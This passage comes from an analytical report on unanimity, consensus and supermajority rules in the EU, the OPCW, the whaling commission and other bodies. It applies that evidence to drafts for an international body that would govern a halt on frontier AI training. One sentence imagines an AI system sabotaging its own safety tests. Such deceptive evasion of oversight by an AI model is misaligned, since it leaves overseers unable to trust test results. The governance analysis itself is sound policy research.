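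The count also misses issues that never reach the agenda. Greece blocked the opening of accession talks with what is now North Macedonia for over a decade because of a dispute over the country's name. If governments know that one of them will refuse, the others may stop raising the issue, so a long blockage can produce fewer recorded vetoes than a short one over an issue raised every month.

Finally, a government can let another take the blame. Suppose four governments oppose a sanctions proposal and one of them has already announced a veto. The other three can keep quiet and still get what they want, so the tracker records one opponent instead of four. Other governments may have welcomed some of Hungary's 21 vetoes. France's and Greece's demands in 2026 fit this explanation, since Orbán, the habitual vetoer, was gone, but the two governments may just have copied a tactic that had worked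 for him.

Successful veto threats are also missing from the tracker. Ovádek calls recorded vetoes the peak of the iceberg, because the EU often changes a text or releases money to avoid a veto. Earlier in the process, according to Human Rights Watch, the EU's diplomatic service writes unambitious drafts because it expects vetoes. A weak statement that passes unanimously does not appear in the tracker.

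Governments can also avoid a veto. In December 2023 they persuaded Orbán to leave the room while the other 26 leaders approved the opening of membership talks with Ukraine. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) finds that strong pressure from key member states has repeatedly made Hungary withdraw its vetoes. The Commission can base a proposal on a treaty article that requires only a qualified majority, as it did for parts of its defence industry plans.

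### How many unanimous decisions pass

Forty-eight vetoes show that a single government can stop or delay action that many others want, but not how often this happens, because that also depends on how many decisions passed unanimously in the same period. Governments would have vetoed about a third of decisions if they attempted ten a year, and about 1% if they attempted 300.

Ovádek's tracker doesn't include this number, but other data allow a partial estimate. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi's Council data contain 1,154 laws from 2010 to 2021. If about a fifth of these needed unanimity, as is usual for EU legislation, around 230 laws passed under that rule in 12 years. This estimate is rough and leaves out most foreign policy decisions, which are not legislation and account for many of the vetoes.

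The sanctions on Russia allow a better-matched comparison of vetoes and decisions. By July 2026 the EU had adopted 21 packages of sanctions, each requiring unanimity. The list of sanctioned people and companies must be renewed every March and September, so ten renewals fell due between the invasion and September 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *EU extends Russia sanctions talks over Usmanov delisting dispute*, the September 2026 delay was the first since the war began, so the other nine passed on time. Someone who looked only at the vetoes would probably expect a worse record.

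A renewal can face obstruction and still pass on time. Members often argued until the last moment, largely because of demands from Hungary and Slovakia, and some may have won concessions. The rate of obstruction across the ten renewals is 0% if it counts only failures and 10% if it counts delays. Nobody has measured the rate of concessions.

### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed forum in Geneva for negotiating arms control treaties, is a more extreme case. Its rules of procedure require its 65 members to decide everything by consensus, including the programme of work they must agree on each year before they can negotiate.

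The Conference completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and then negotiated a ban on nuclear tests, but India blocked the ban's adoption in August 1996. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt texts by vote, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

The Conference has not completed a treaty since then. In 1998 it set up a committee to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, but the committee met for only a few weeks. In 2009 members agreed on a programme of work that again included these negotiations, but Pakistan prevented them from starting, arguing that a ban on new production would make India's larger stockpile permanent. In several later years, members set up groups to discuss various subjects, but none has produced a treaty.

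The denominator is hardly a problem here, because a body whose purpose is to negotiate treaties has produced none in 30 years. Counting vetoes would miss most of this inaction, since a member doesn't have to block a treaty if negotiations never begin.

The record doesn't prove that the consensus rule is the only cause, however. The Conference completed the chemical weapons treaty under the same rule, so the members' interests must also matter. Outvoting a state that objected might not have helped much. The test ban treaty can take effect only if 44 named states ratify it, and India, one of them, has never signed. A majority could have negotiated a fissile material ban without Pakistan, but Pakistan could then have stayed outside it and continued production.

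### Votes at the chemical weapons organization

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 members, also aims for consensus but can vote if members can't agree. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chair of the OPCW's conference of members must first postpone the vote for 24 hours and use the time to seek agreement. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting, not counting abstentions, can decide a matter of substance.

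The conference used this rule in June 2018. A joint UN-OPCW investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria had ended in November 2017, after Russia vetoed its renewal in the UN Security Council. OPCW inspectors could still establish whether an attack had taken place, but not who had carried it out. Britain proposed giving the organization the power to identify those responsible, and the conference agreed by 82 votes to 24, with Russia and Syria among the opponents. The 82 were only 42% of the membership but well over two thirds of the votes cast.

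Further votes followed:

| Decision | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018: identify those responsible for attacks | 82 | 24 | 71 |
| November 2018: budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 84 |
| July 2020: deadline for Syria to declare its weapons | 29 | 3 | 28 |
| April 2021: suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 | 68 |

The Executive Council, a smaller body of 41 members, made the 2020 decision. Its decisions need votes in favour from two thirds of all members. Nine members abstained, so the decision passed with one vote to spare. Under a consensus rule, a single opponent could have blocked any of the four decisions.

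The 2018 decision led to a new investigation team, which concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team's later reports blamed Syrian government forces for further attacks, including the one on Douma in 2018, and the Islamic State group for another. Because Syria missed the 2020 deadline, it became the first member to have its voting rights suspended.

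The majority could not make Syria cooperate, though. The Syrian government of the time rejected the team's authority and refused to let it visit the sites, so the investigators relied on interviews, samples, satellite images and other evidence.

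## Votes to impose, renew and lift international bans

The OPCW's members could settle each question about Syria with a single vote, but members may have to reconsider a ban repeatedly over many years. The rule for ending or renewing a ban therefore matters as much as the rule for adopting it.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set all commercial catch limits to zero, and they stay at zero unless three quarters of the votes cast are for changing them. By contrast, when the EU froze the Russian central bank reserves held there in 2022, the freeze had to be renewed regularly, and until December 2025 it would have lapsed if any member government had refused.

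### How the whaling moratorium passed

The IWC, founded in 1946, regulates whaling through the Schedule, a list of binding rules attached to its treaty. Changing the Schedule takes three quarters of the votes for and against. Proposals for a moratorium failed to reach that share in 1972, 1973 and 1974, according to the EIA, a campaign group. NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* reports that a 1980 proposal to ban hunting sperm whales got 14 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. That was 70%, one vote short of passing.

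On 23 July 1982 the Commission adopted zero catch limits for all commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. The 78% majority was one vote more than necessary. If abstentions had counted, the share would have been 68% and the proposal would have failed. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, eight members still had whaling industries, and all of them except Spain voted against.

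New members probably made the difference. The IWC had 24 members in 1980, and 37 voted in 1982, so at least 13 of the voters had joined in between. Yes votes rose by 11 and no votes by only one. The two proposals differed, but a fixed membership of 24 would have found it much harder to reach 75%.

The new paragraph set catch limits at zero for the 1986 coastal season, the 1985/86 season at sea "and thereafter", so it had no expiry date (Today in Conservation, *Commercial Whaling Banned (1982)*, 2020). It also required the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits, but the limits would stay at zero if members could not agree on new ones.

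### Attempts to loosen or lift it

Whaling states often asked for exceptions to the whaling ban instead of its repeal. In 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whaling Nations Try to Chip Away at International Commission Ban*, Norway wanted a separate category for small-scale coastal whaling, and Japan wanted an emergency allocation of minke whales. Japan kept asking, and the International Whaling Commission (1999) records that members again declined to let Japanese coastal communities take 50 minke whales.

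The table gives the counts for the main votes and the number needed to pass, based on the votes cast. Statements without legal force need only a simple majority.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Ban on hunting sperm whales | 14 | 6 | 70% | 15 |
| 1982 | Zero limits for all commercial whaling | 25 | 7 | 78% | 24 |
| 2006 | Statement that the ban is no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 51% | 33 |
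| 2018 | Japan's plan to resume commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 40% | 51 |
| 2024 | Statement supporting the ban | 37 | 12 | 76% | 25 |
| 2024 | Whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic | 40 | 14 | 74% | 41 |

Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* describes the 2006 vote, in which opponents of the ban won a majority of one. The vote had no legal effect because lifting the ban would have taken 49 of the 65 votes.

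In September 2018 Japan proposed a new committee to recommend catches from healthy whale stocks. The same package would have lowered the three-quarters threshold to a simple majority, according to Gazeta's *Proposta que abria espaço pra liberação da caça de baleias é barrada*. When members failed to reach consensus, Japan insisted on a vote and lost 27 to 41, with two abstentions, according to One Green Planet.

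Later attempts to loosen the commercial whaling moratorium ended without a vote. Antigua and Barbuda, which has no whaling industry, proposed overturning it in 2024, but eNCA's *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru* reports that the proposal was withdrawn. Its 2026 draft, which Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored, called for talks on the "sustainable use" of whales and opened a path back to commercial hunting. Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that the draft was no longer under consideration by the last day of the meeting in Hobart.

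### The threshold or the missing majority

In 2018 the threshold made no difference, because Japan's plan was eight votes short of even a simple majority. The 37 to 12 vote in 2024, reported in the EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, also suggests that the ban did not depend on the threshold, although Japan had left by then. The 2006 vote is the only one in the table with a simple majority against the ban, so it is the only one where the threshold may have kept the ban in place.

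Even under simple majority rule, the ban might not have ended in 2006. Some of the 33 governments may have supported a symbolic statement but would have hesitated to reopen commercial hunting. If the ban had ended, it might have returned soon afterwards, because a majority of one could have disappeared at the next meeting.

The vote counts may still understate the threshold's effect, because the threshold also influences how hard each side works for extra votes. Environmental groups accuse Japan of buying support with aid. OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* cites that country's own IWC commissioner, who put Japanese assistance at more than $200 million over two decades. In 2006, Japan's side won 33 votes, enough to adopt a statement but not to end the ban. If 33 votes had been enough to end it, both sides would have had more reason to recruit members, and it is impossible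 to know which would have won.

The ban survived in 2018 because its opponents lacked a majority, which is probably also why nobody has forced a vote on lifting it since. The threshold for lifting the ban may also have protected it around 2006, and would do so again if opponents regained a narrow majority.

The threshold also makes new restrictions harder to adopt. It delayed protection for sperm whales in 1980 and has repeatedly blocked the South Atlantic sanctuary. In 2024, the sanctuary missed 75% by a single vote, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024). It would have passed if one opponent had abstained or two more members had voted for it. In October 2026 it fell four votes short. Greenpeace complained that Finland and Luxembourg, which support the sanctuary, did not attend, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

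### How the outvoted whaling states kept hunting

The whaling treaty exempts a government from a new rule if it formally objects within 90 days. The Soviet Union, Japan and Norway objected to the zero catch limits. According to *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1985), the Soviet Union asked the Commission in 1985 to record that the limits did not bind these three countries. A footnote in the Schedule still exempts any government that has not withdrawn its objection.

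Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The International Whaling Commission called on it to stop in 1995, 1996 and 1997, and Norway responded by raising its quota, which the Commission criticized in *Resolution 1998-1* (1998). The other members had a large majority but no way to enforce these calls.

Japan later withdrew its objection and hunted under a clause that permits whaling for scientific research. Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice and won in 2014, as Mongabay (2026) recounts. After the 2018 defeat, Japan's minister hinted that Japan would reconsider its membership, according to The Canary (2018). Japan left in 2019, giving up its vote but freeing itself from the ban, and resumed commercial whaling the same year.

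Iceland voted against the moratorium in 1982 but lodged no objection, so the zero catch limits bound it. It left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and tried to return in 2001 with a reservation exempting it from the ban. The Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001) records that members rejected the reservation by 19 votes to none, with three abstentions, while 16 refused to vote because they considered the motion illegal. The chair ruled that Iceland could attend only as an observer, and members upheld the ruling by 18 votes to 16. Iceland nevertheless rejoined in 2002 with a reservation. Argentina, Mexico and the Netherlands formally objected, and the Dutch Treaty Database shows that Mexico refused to regard Iceland as a member. Icelandic whalers resumed commercial hunting in 2006.

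These three countries killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to the EIA (2024). That is about 1,200 a year. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) puts the total for the whole 20th century at nearly three million, or about 30,000 a year. Whaling was already declining in the 1970s because stocks were exhausted, so the moratorium cannot account for the whole difference.

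Letting countries opt out or leave may have helped the whaling ban last. Governments that could keep hunting had less reason to fight for repeal, and Japan's departure removed a leading opponent's vote. But a restriction that its strongest opponents can opt out of works only if their activity does limited harm to everyone else. Norway's 2026 quota of 1,400 minke whales, for example, does not undo the protection of fin whales in the Southern Ocean.

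Outvoted members may also try to obstruct other business. In Hobart, according to OceanCare's *IWC70*, Antigua and Barbuda tried and failed to prevent an increase in the Commission's budget, and then to block the budget itself.

### A freeze that every government had to renew

After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU barred its banks and depositories from releasing the Russian central bank's reserves. The ban covers about €210 billion, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court*, and most of it is at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium.

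The EU imposes sanctions in two legal steps. Governments first adopt a foreign policy decision, which requires unanimity, and then a regulation to implement it, which requires only a qualified majority. Verfassungsblog's *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* (2025) explains that in practice the Council puts nearly all the details into the unanimous decision and gives it an expiry date. The Council's own guidelines do not make an expiry date standard, so the six-month limit, which gave each government a veto over every renewal, was the governments' own choice.

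Hungary repeatedly threatened to use that veto and backed down each time, according to Ukrinform's *EU backs indefinite freeze of Russian assets*. The freeze never lapsed, but by late 2025 the Commission wanted to use the frozen assets to back a large loan to Ukraine. If one government then refused to renew the freeze, the assets would return to Russia, and Belgium might owe Moscow hundreds of billions of euros. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives this risk as the reason for the rule change.

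There was also outside pressure from an early American peace plan, which would have put some of the frozen money into US-led reconstruction projects and given half the profits to the United States (Kreilinger, 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*).

### The switch to Article 122

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" in a spirit of solidarity. The Council acts by qualified majority on a Commission proposal, and the European Parliament has no vote. Governments used the article during the euro crisis, the pandemic and the 2022 energy shortage.

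To use it, the Council of the European Union had to justify the freeze on economic grounds. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) argues in its preamble that Russia would spend the returned money on the war and on sabotage inside the EU, which would reduce growth and force governments to spend more on defence and refugees.

The ambassadors agreed on the text on 11 December 2025, and the Council adopted it in writing the next day. The press reported a large majority but gave no count. An EU diplomat quoted by Ukrinform expected Hungary and Slovakia to vote against. Gros (2025), in *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto*, claims instead that Hungary and its partners chose not to object. But Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, publicly called the step unlawful. The two accounts may be partly compatible. Kreilinger notes that the Council can vote in writing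 only if all members agree to that procedure, so Hungary may have agreed to a written vote while opposing the measure.

Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta accepted the measure but reportedly added a statement to the minutes that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy.

The regulation bans any transfer of the assets and has no expiry date. The Commission must review it by 31 December 2026 and every year after. The measures are supposed to end when three conditions are met: Russia stops the war, it pays enough reparations for reconstruction to cost the EU nothing, and its actions no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy. Even then, the Council has to amend the regulation on a proposal from the Commission. A majority of governments that wanted to return the money therefore could not do so until the Commission proposed it.

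### Lawsuits and retaliation

Russia's central bank challenged the regulation in the EU's General Court on 27 February 2026 (case T-150/26). It argues that the regulation violates its property rights, its access to the courts and the immunity of states. It also claims that the Council used a majority vote to get around the unanimity that sanctions require. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze mainly serves foreign policy and so exceeds what Article 122 allows.

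In October 2026 the court allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the High Representative to join the case on the Council's side, over the bank's objections, according to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta are not among the 12. If the court annulled the regulation, the freeze would presumably depend on unanimous renewals again.

Hungary's own lawsuit instead challenged the use of frozen assets for aid to Ukraine. Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026) reports that the General Court dismissed it in September 2026 because the court has no jurisdiction over foreign policy decisions.

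Kreilinger had warned that the workaround could provoke vetoes on other subjects. Hungary vetoed the Ukraine loan ten weeks after the regulation passed, but it blamed the pipeline dispute, so the two may not be connected. Still, an outvoted EU government deals with the same partners on many subjects, some of which require its consent.

### Votes to end and votes to continue

A high voting threshold favours whatever happens when no decision passes. It protects the whaling ban, which continues unless members agree to lift it, but it endangered the asset freeze, which until December 2025 would have lapsed unless members agreed to renew it.

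The Council replaced unanimity with a qualified majority and, at the same time, replaced a freeze that expired with one that lasts until someone ends it. The effects of these two changes are easier to see separately.

| | Unanimity | Qualified majority |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze expires unless renewed | any one state can end it | a blocking minority can end it |
| Freeze lasts until lifted | any one state can keep it | a blocking minority can keep it |

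The old rule is in the top left cell and the new one is in the bottom right. Six-month renewals by qualified majority would have been enough to stop Hungary and Slovakia from ending the freeze, since a blocking minority takes at least four states. Removing the expiry date while keeping unanimity would also have stopped them, but then Estonia or Poland alone could have kept the assets frozen indefinitely, even after a peace settlement that the other 26 states accepted.

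The risk that a freeze lapses also grows with each renewal. Suppose each of 27 governments is 99% likely to support any given renewal, independently of the others. All 27 would agree 76% of the time, so a freeze that needs unanimous renewal every six months would have only about a 7% chance of surviving ten renewals, or five years. With a qualified majority, it would be practically certain to survive.

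The actual freeze survived roughly seven renewals under unanimity, although its chance of doing so was only about 15% by this calculation. Governments evidently did not vote independently. Refusing to renew would have isolated Hungary from nearly all its partners, and Hungary could use the threat of refusal to ask for something else, such as the release of EU funds that the Commission was withholding.

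The new rule carries the opposite risk. If Russia ended the war but paid no reparations, a minority of governments could keep the assets frozen even if most wanted to return them as part of a settlement. A minority can also keep the whaling ban in place, whatever the state of the whale stocks. With 68 votes cast, as in 2018, it takes only 18 votes against lifting the ban to keep it.

The two organizations also differ in how easily a majority can get around the voting rule. The Council found another treaty article with a lower threshold, and the courts have yet to decide whether it was entitled to use it. The IWC's three-quarters rule is in its founding treaty, and Japan's attempt to lower it failed along with the rest of its package of proposals. Japan could leave the Commission and hunt in its own waters, but leaving the EU would not give Hungary control of the assets in Belgium.

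## What the findings predict for a body governing an AI halt

The whaling moratorium and the EU's asset freeze were already in force when governments argued over how to end them. In early December 2026, there was no halt on frontier AI development and no international body that could order or lift one, and no governments were publicly negotiating to create such a body. The only voting rules for a halt body are those researchers have proposed.

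### What governments were negotiating in late 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the countries to notify each other of incidents, such as an AI agent from one country breaking into websites in the other, but did not expect talks on comprehensive governance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share testing methods while continuing to compete (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

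After Trump and Xi met in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions this, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Trump also said both leaders want regulations, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his administration tightened controls on chip exports the same week.

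Wider forums have not gone further. The United States planned to press the G20 group of large economies not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. Its four aims are human control, transparency about risks, independent assessment and public benefit (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*). The plan does not aim to stop AI development (the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan), and it needs American and Chinese approval (enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarizing a Politico report). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called in November for talks on a framework for managing AI risks, whose purpose he said was "not to stop innovation" (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

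The longest-running AI negotiation concerns autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed in Geneva for 14 years under a UN convention that requires all members to agree. In November 2026, nearly 100 of the more than 120 countries taking part wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them (Mother Jones, *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations*, 2026). The conference ended with a promise to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

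Roughly 80% of participants wanted binding rules, which would have been enough under a two-thirds or three-quarters rule. The consensus rule therefore probably delayed the start of treaty negotiations. It is less clear that it delayed effective limits, because the opponents make the weapons and could have stayed out of a treaty.

### Voting rules in the published drafts

Researchers have drafted treaties for a global halt since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization concerned with the risk that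 AI escapes human control. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of total computation. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The draft would also ban research that makes AI more capable with the same amount of computation.

An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern the halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that these two may "perhaps ultimately" remain its only members. The Council would decide by consensus, and if its members disagree, nothing changes. Each member could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the halt day to day. Amendments and inspections of suspected sites would also need the Council's consensus. The agreement would have no end date, but all parties would meet every three years to review it.

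The consensus rule has one exception. When inaction would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General can change the training thresholds immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

The halt continues until both governments agree to lift it, so either can keep it in place. But an emergency restriction ends unless both governments approve it, so either can end it by withholding approval.

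The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets a different rule in Article III. Its Executive Council has 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by region. Each has one vote and none has a veto. The Council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then decides by a simple majority of those present and voting. Two thirds of the members form a quorum, so at a meeting of ten, six could pass a decision over the objections of the United States and China. Only appointing or removing the Director-General requires a two-thirds majority.

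Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a halt for everyone except one project. Nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany but not China, would jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ban all other frontier training. Votes would depend on investment, and the United States would hold 52%, so it could take most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would need support from members with nearly 15% of the votes and from at least five other founders. The other members could decide nothing without the United States. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that such a coalition would be less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council than a UN-led project, but also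 less legitimate.

Some proposals don't specify a voting rule. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures and scientists have signed, asks governments to ban the most dangerous uses of AI by the end of 2026 and to create an international body to oversee the bans. It leaves the procedures to governments, according to the Ukrainian outlet Mezha.

If governments created a halt body, the earlier evidence suggests its most powerful members would insist on a veto. Blake and Payton found that security organizations are much more likely than others to require unanimity, and powerful governments accept majority voting more easily where the decisions mostly affect other countries, as at the IMF. A halt would bind the United States and China more than anyone else, so the book's simple majority rule is probably the least likely of these rules to survive negotiation.

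### Lifting the halt by unanimous vote

A halt that ends only when every member votes to lift it will probably last longer than most members want. How much longer depends on the number of members.

The table assumes that members decide independently. It also assumes that each member is 90% likely to support lifting the halt or, if the halt expires every six months, 99% likely to support each renewal. The last two columns show the chance that the halt survives ten renewals, or five years.

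| Members | Lifting passes, unanimity | Lifting passes, two thirds | Survives ten renewals, unanimity | Survives ten renewals, two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 92% | 61% | 99% |
| 15 | 21% | over 99% | 22% | over 99% |

With two members, majority voting and unanimity are the same rule, because a majority of two is both members. Much of the research on voting rules therefore has little bearing on a council of only the United States and China. It becomes relevant if the council expands, as Scher and colleagues expect it might. Admitting three more members under unanimity would cut the chance of lifting the halt from 81% to 59%.

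The direction of this prediction follows from the rule, but the predicted sizes are unreliable. Governments influence each other and respond to the same evidence, which narrows the gap between unanimity and majority rule. A strict rule for lifting the halt would also matter only in years when most members wanted to lift it. At the whaling commission, most members seem to have wanted to lift its moratorium only around 2006.

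Unanimity also limits how far the halt can loosen. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, China wants 10²⁵ and the United States 10²⁶, and each prefers the option closer to its own in powers of ten. Both would vote for 10²⁵. But if the United States could make a single offer that China had to accept or refuse, it could get almost 10²⁶, because China would still find that slightly better than no change. If China wanted to stay at 10²⁴, it would refuse any increase unless it got something else in return. The more cautious government would therefore decide whether the threshold rises, and the one that writes the proposal would strongly influence how far.

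Whether a delay in lifting the halt is a mistake depends on how safe lifting it would be. The experiment by Bouton and colleagues is more useful for judging this than the duration studies. In the experiment, unanimity led to fewer errors than simple majority when one member could have near proof that a change was wrong, but to more errors when everyone had only weak evidence.

A halt body could face either situation. One government might catch an AI system sabotaging its own safety tests, which would be close to proof that lifting the halt would be dangerous. At other times, members would have only expert opinions and mixed test results, and at least one of them would nearly always have doubts. A unanimity rule would then keep the halt in place even when the evidence as a whole favoured lifting it.

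Majority rule with a separate veto did well in both situations, as long as members could vote no without blocking. This suggests that a ballot on lifting the halt should offer "no" and "block" as separate choices. This evidence comes from a single well-controlled experiment with students.

### Renewing the halt by unanimous vote

A halt that expires unless every member renews it has the opposite weakness, because any member can end it. In the table, a 15-member body has only a 22% chance of keeping the halt for five years, even though each member is 99% likely to support each renewal.

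The EU's record suggests that such a halt would lapse less often than this. The freeze on Russia's central bank reserves never lapsed under unanimity, and the sanctions list was renewed late only once. But members could ask for concessions in return for their votes, as France did in 2026. This suggests that a halt body would usually renew on time but would sometimes have to grant concessions to do so. The evidence is moderately strong because it comes from real governments making security policy, but it covers only one organization and a few cases.

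The member that minds the halt expiring least has the most bargaining power, and it could be a government that expects to win a renewed race or one that doubts the danger is serious.

Under MIRI's draft, the Director-General could use an emergency restriction to lower the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP if a new training method made small runs more dangerous. China could then refuse to approve the change unless the United States relaxed its chip export controls, and the United States would have 30 days to decide whether the restriction was worth relaxing them.

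Renewal votes also make a halt depend on the politics of every member. Hungary stopped blocking much of the EU's aid to Ukraine after a change of government, and an election could also turn a supporter of the halt into an opponent. The new government could then end the halt by voting no at the next renewal, whereas under MIRI's draft it would need the other member's consent or would have to withdraw with 12 months' notice.

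### A supermajority that members seldom use

If a halt body could decide by a two-thirds vote but usually waited for consensus, nearly all its recorded decisions would be unanimous. It would probably still decide faster than a body in which every member had a veto, because members would know they could be outvoted.

The best evidence on how voting rules affect speed is Golub and Ovádek's study of the 1970s, when the EU Council rarely voted. They estimate that pending regulations after 1974 were about 36% more likely to pass in a given period under qualified majority voting (QMV) than under unanimity. The regulations under QMV may have covered easier subjects, so the direction of the effect is plausible but its size is uncertain.

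The threat of a vote pushes a member to compromise only if the majority can do without that member. Outvoting Syria at the OPCW, for example, did not make it cooperate. A halt body could probably outvote a country with little AI development, but outvoting the United States or China might end the halt. Those two would therefore have an informal veto whatever the treaty said, while smaller members would face pressure to compromise.

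A supermajority rule would also have less effect if several members opposed a change together, because EU ministers seem to keep negotiating even with groups too small to block a decision.

### Moving from consensus to voting

If consensus proves too slow, members might agree to vote instead. Sommerer and colleagues' estimates suggest that the body would then make more decisions in the long run, but that an ordinary reform would add only about two a year for a body that makes 20.

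Output might not rise at first, because the estimated immediate effect of a reform is negative for organizations that still pool little authority afterwards. A small reform, such as majority voting only on the budget, would probably leave a halt body in that group, while majority voting on most subjects could move it out. These estimates are statistically weak.

Making more decisions would help with routine work. In MIRI's draft, the technical body keeps a list of permitted training techniques, grants exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and updates the definition of banned research. Any of these decisions can be vetoed, so majority voting could clear a backlog of them. It would have a much less visible effect on decisions about lifting the halt, which might come up only once in several years.

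MIRI's draft also makes such a reform difficult. Changes to the governance structure need an amendment, which requires consensus. A majority of a two-member council is both members, so voting would make no difference until the council grew. But if members enlarged it first and kept consensus, every new member could block the switch to voting. It would be easier to agree on both changes at once, as EU governments have done when they rewrote their voting rules for enlargement. If members made neither change, the founders' choice would probably last, as it has in many other organizations.

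### What a delay might cost

A rough calculation suggests how much a unanimity rule could slow a halt body. The median EU proposal in Schulz and König's data took 156 days. Most of these proposals needed only a qualified majority, so 156 days can serve as an estimate for majority rule. Schulz and König estimate that unanimity takes 4.8 times as long, which would be about 750 days.

AI capabilities can change a great deal in that time. One common measure is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in May 2026, and the AI developer Anthropic, in June 2026, both estimated that this length doubles about every four months. The table shows how much it would grow during each delay. It includes the range around the 4.8 estimate and Golub's finding that qualified majority voting saved only 13% of the time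 on directives after 1979.

| Decision rule | Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 156 days | 1.3 | 2.4 times |
| Unanimity, by Golub's estimate | 179 days | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Unanimity, low end of Schulz and König's range | 608 days | 5.0 | 32 times |
| Unanimity, Schulz and König's main estimate | 750 days | 6.2 | about 70 times |
| Unanimity, high end of their range | 920 days | 7.6 | about 190 times |

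At the start of the delay, an AI system might manage tasks that take a person two working days. If task length doubles every four months, the system would manage tasks of about five working days after 156 days and about 140 working days after 750 days. If it doubles every seven months, task length would grow about 11 times in 750 days instead of about 70 times.

The largest uncertainty is how much of this growth would happen during a halt. Researchers measured the trend while companies were free to train ever larger models, which a halt would forbid. If the halt worked, none of this growth would occur even if members took 750 days to decide whether to lift it. The calculation therefore applies only to growth the halt does not prevent, from sources such as secret projects, countries outside the agreement, permitted training and better ways of using existing models.

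Improvements in training methods that the halt failed to stop would also weaken the training threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the most capable model under a fixed threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that needs 1.6 × 10²⁴ today after 156 days, and one that needs about 9.5 × 10²⁴ after 750 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft bans research into better training methods to slow this decline, so the actual rate would depend on how well the ban worked.

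Because of the drift, an unchanged threshold would gradually permit more capable systems, so the halt would become less strict if the body could not agree to change it. The Director-General's emergency power would help only briefly, because it lasts 30 days and a council as slow as the EU's would take much longer to reach a decision, even under majority rule.

### How far the evidence transfers

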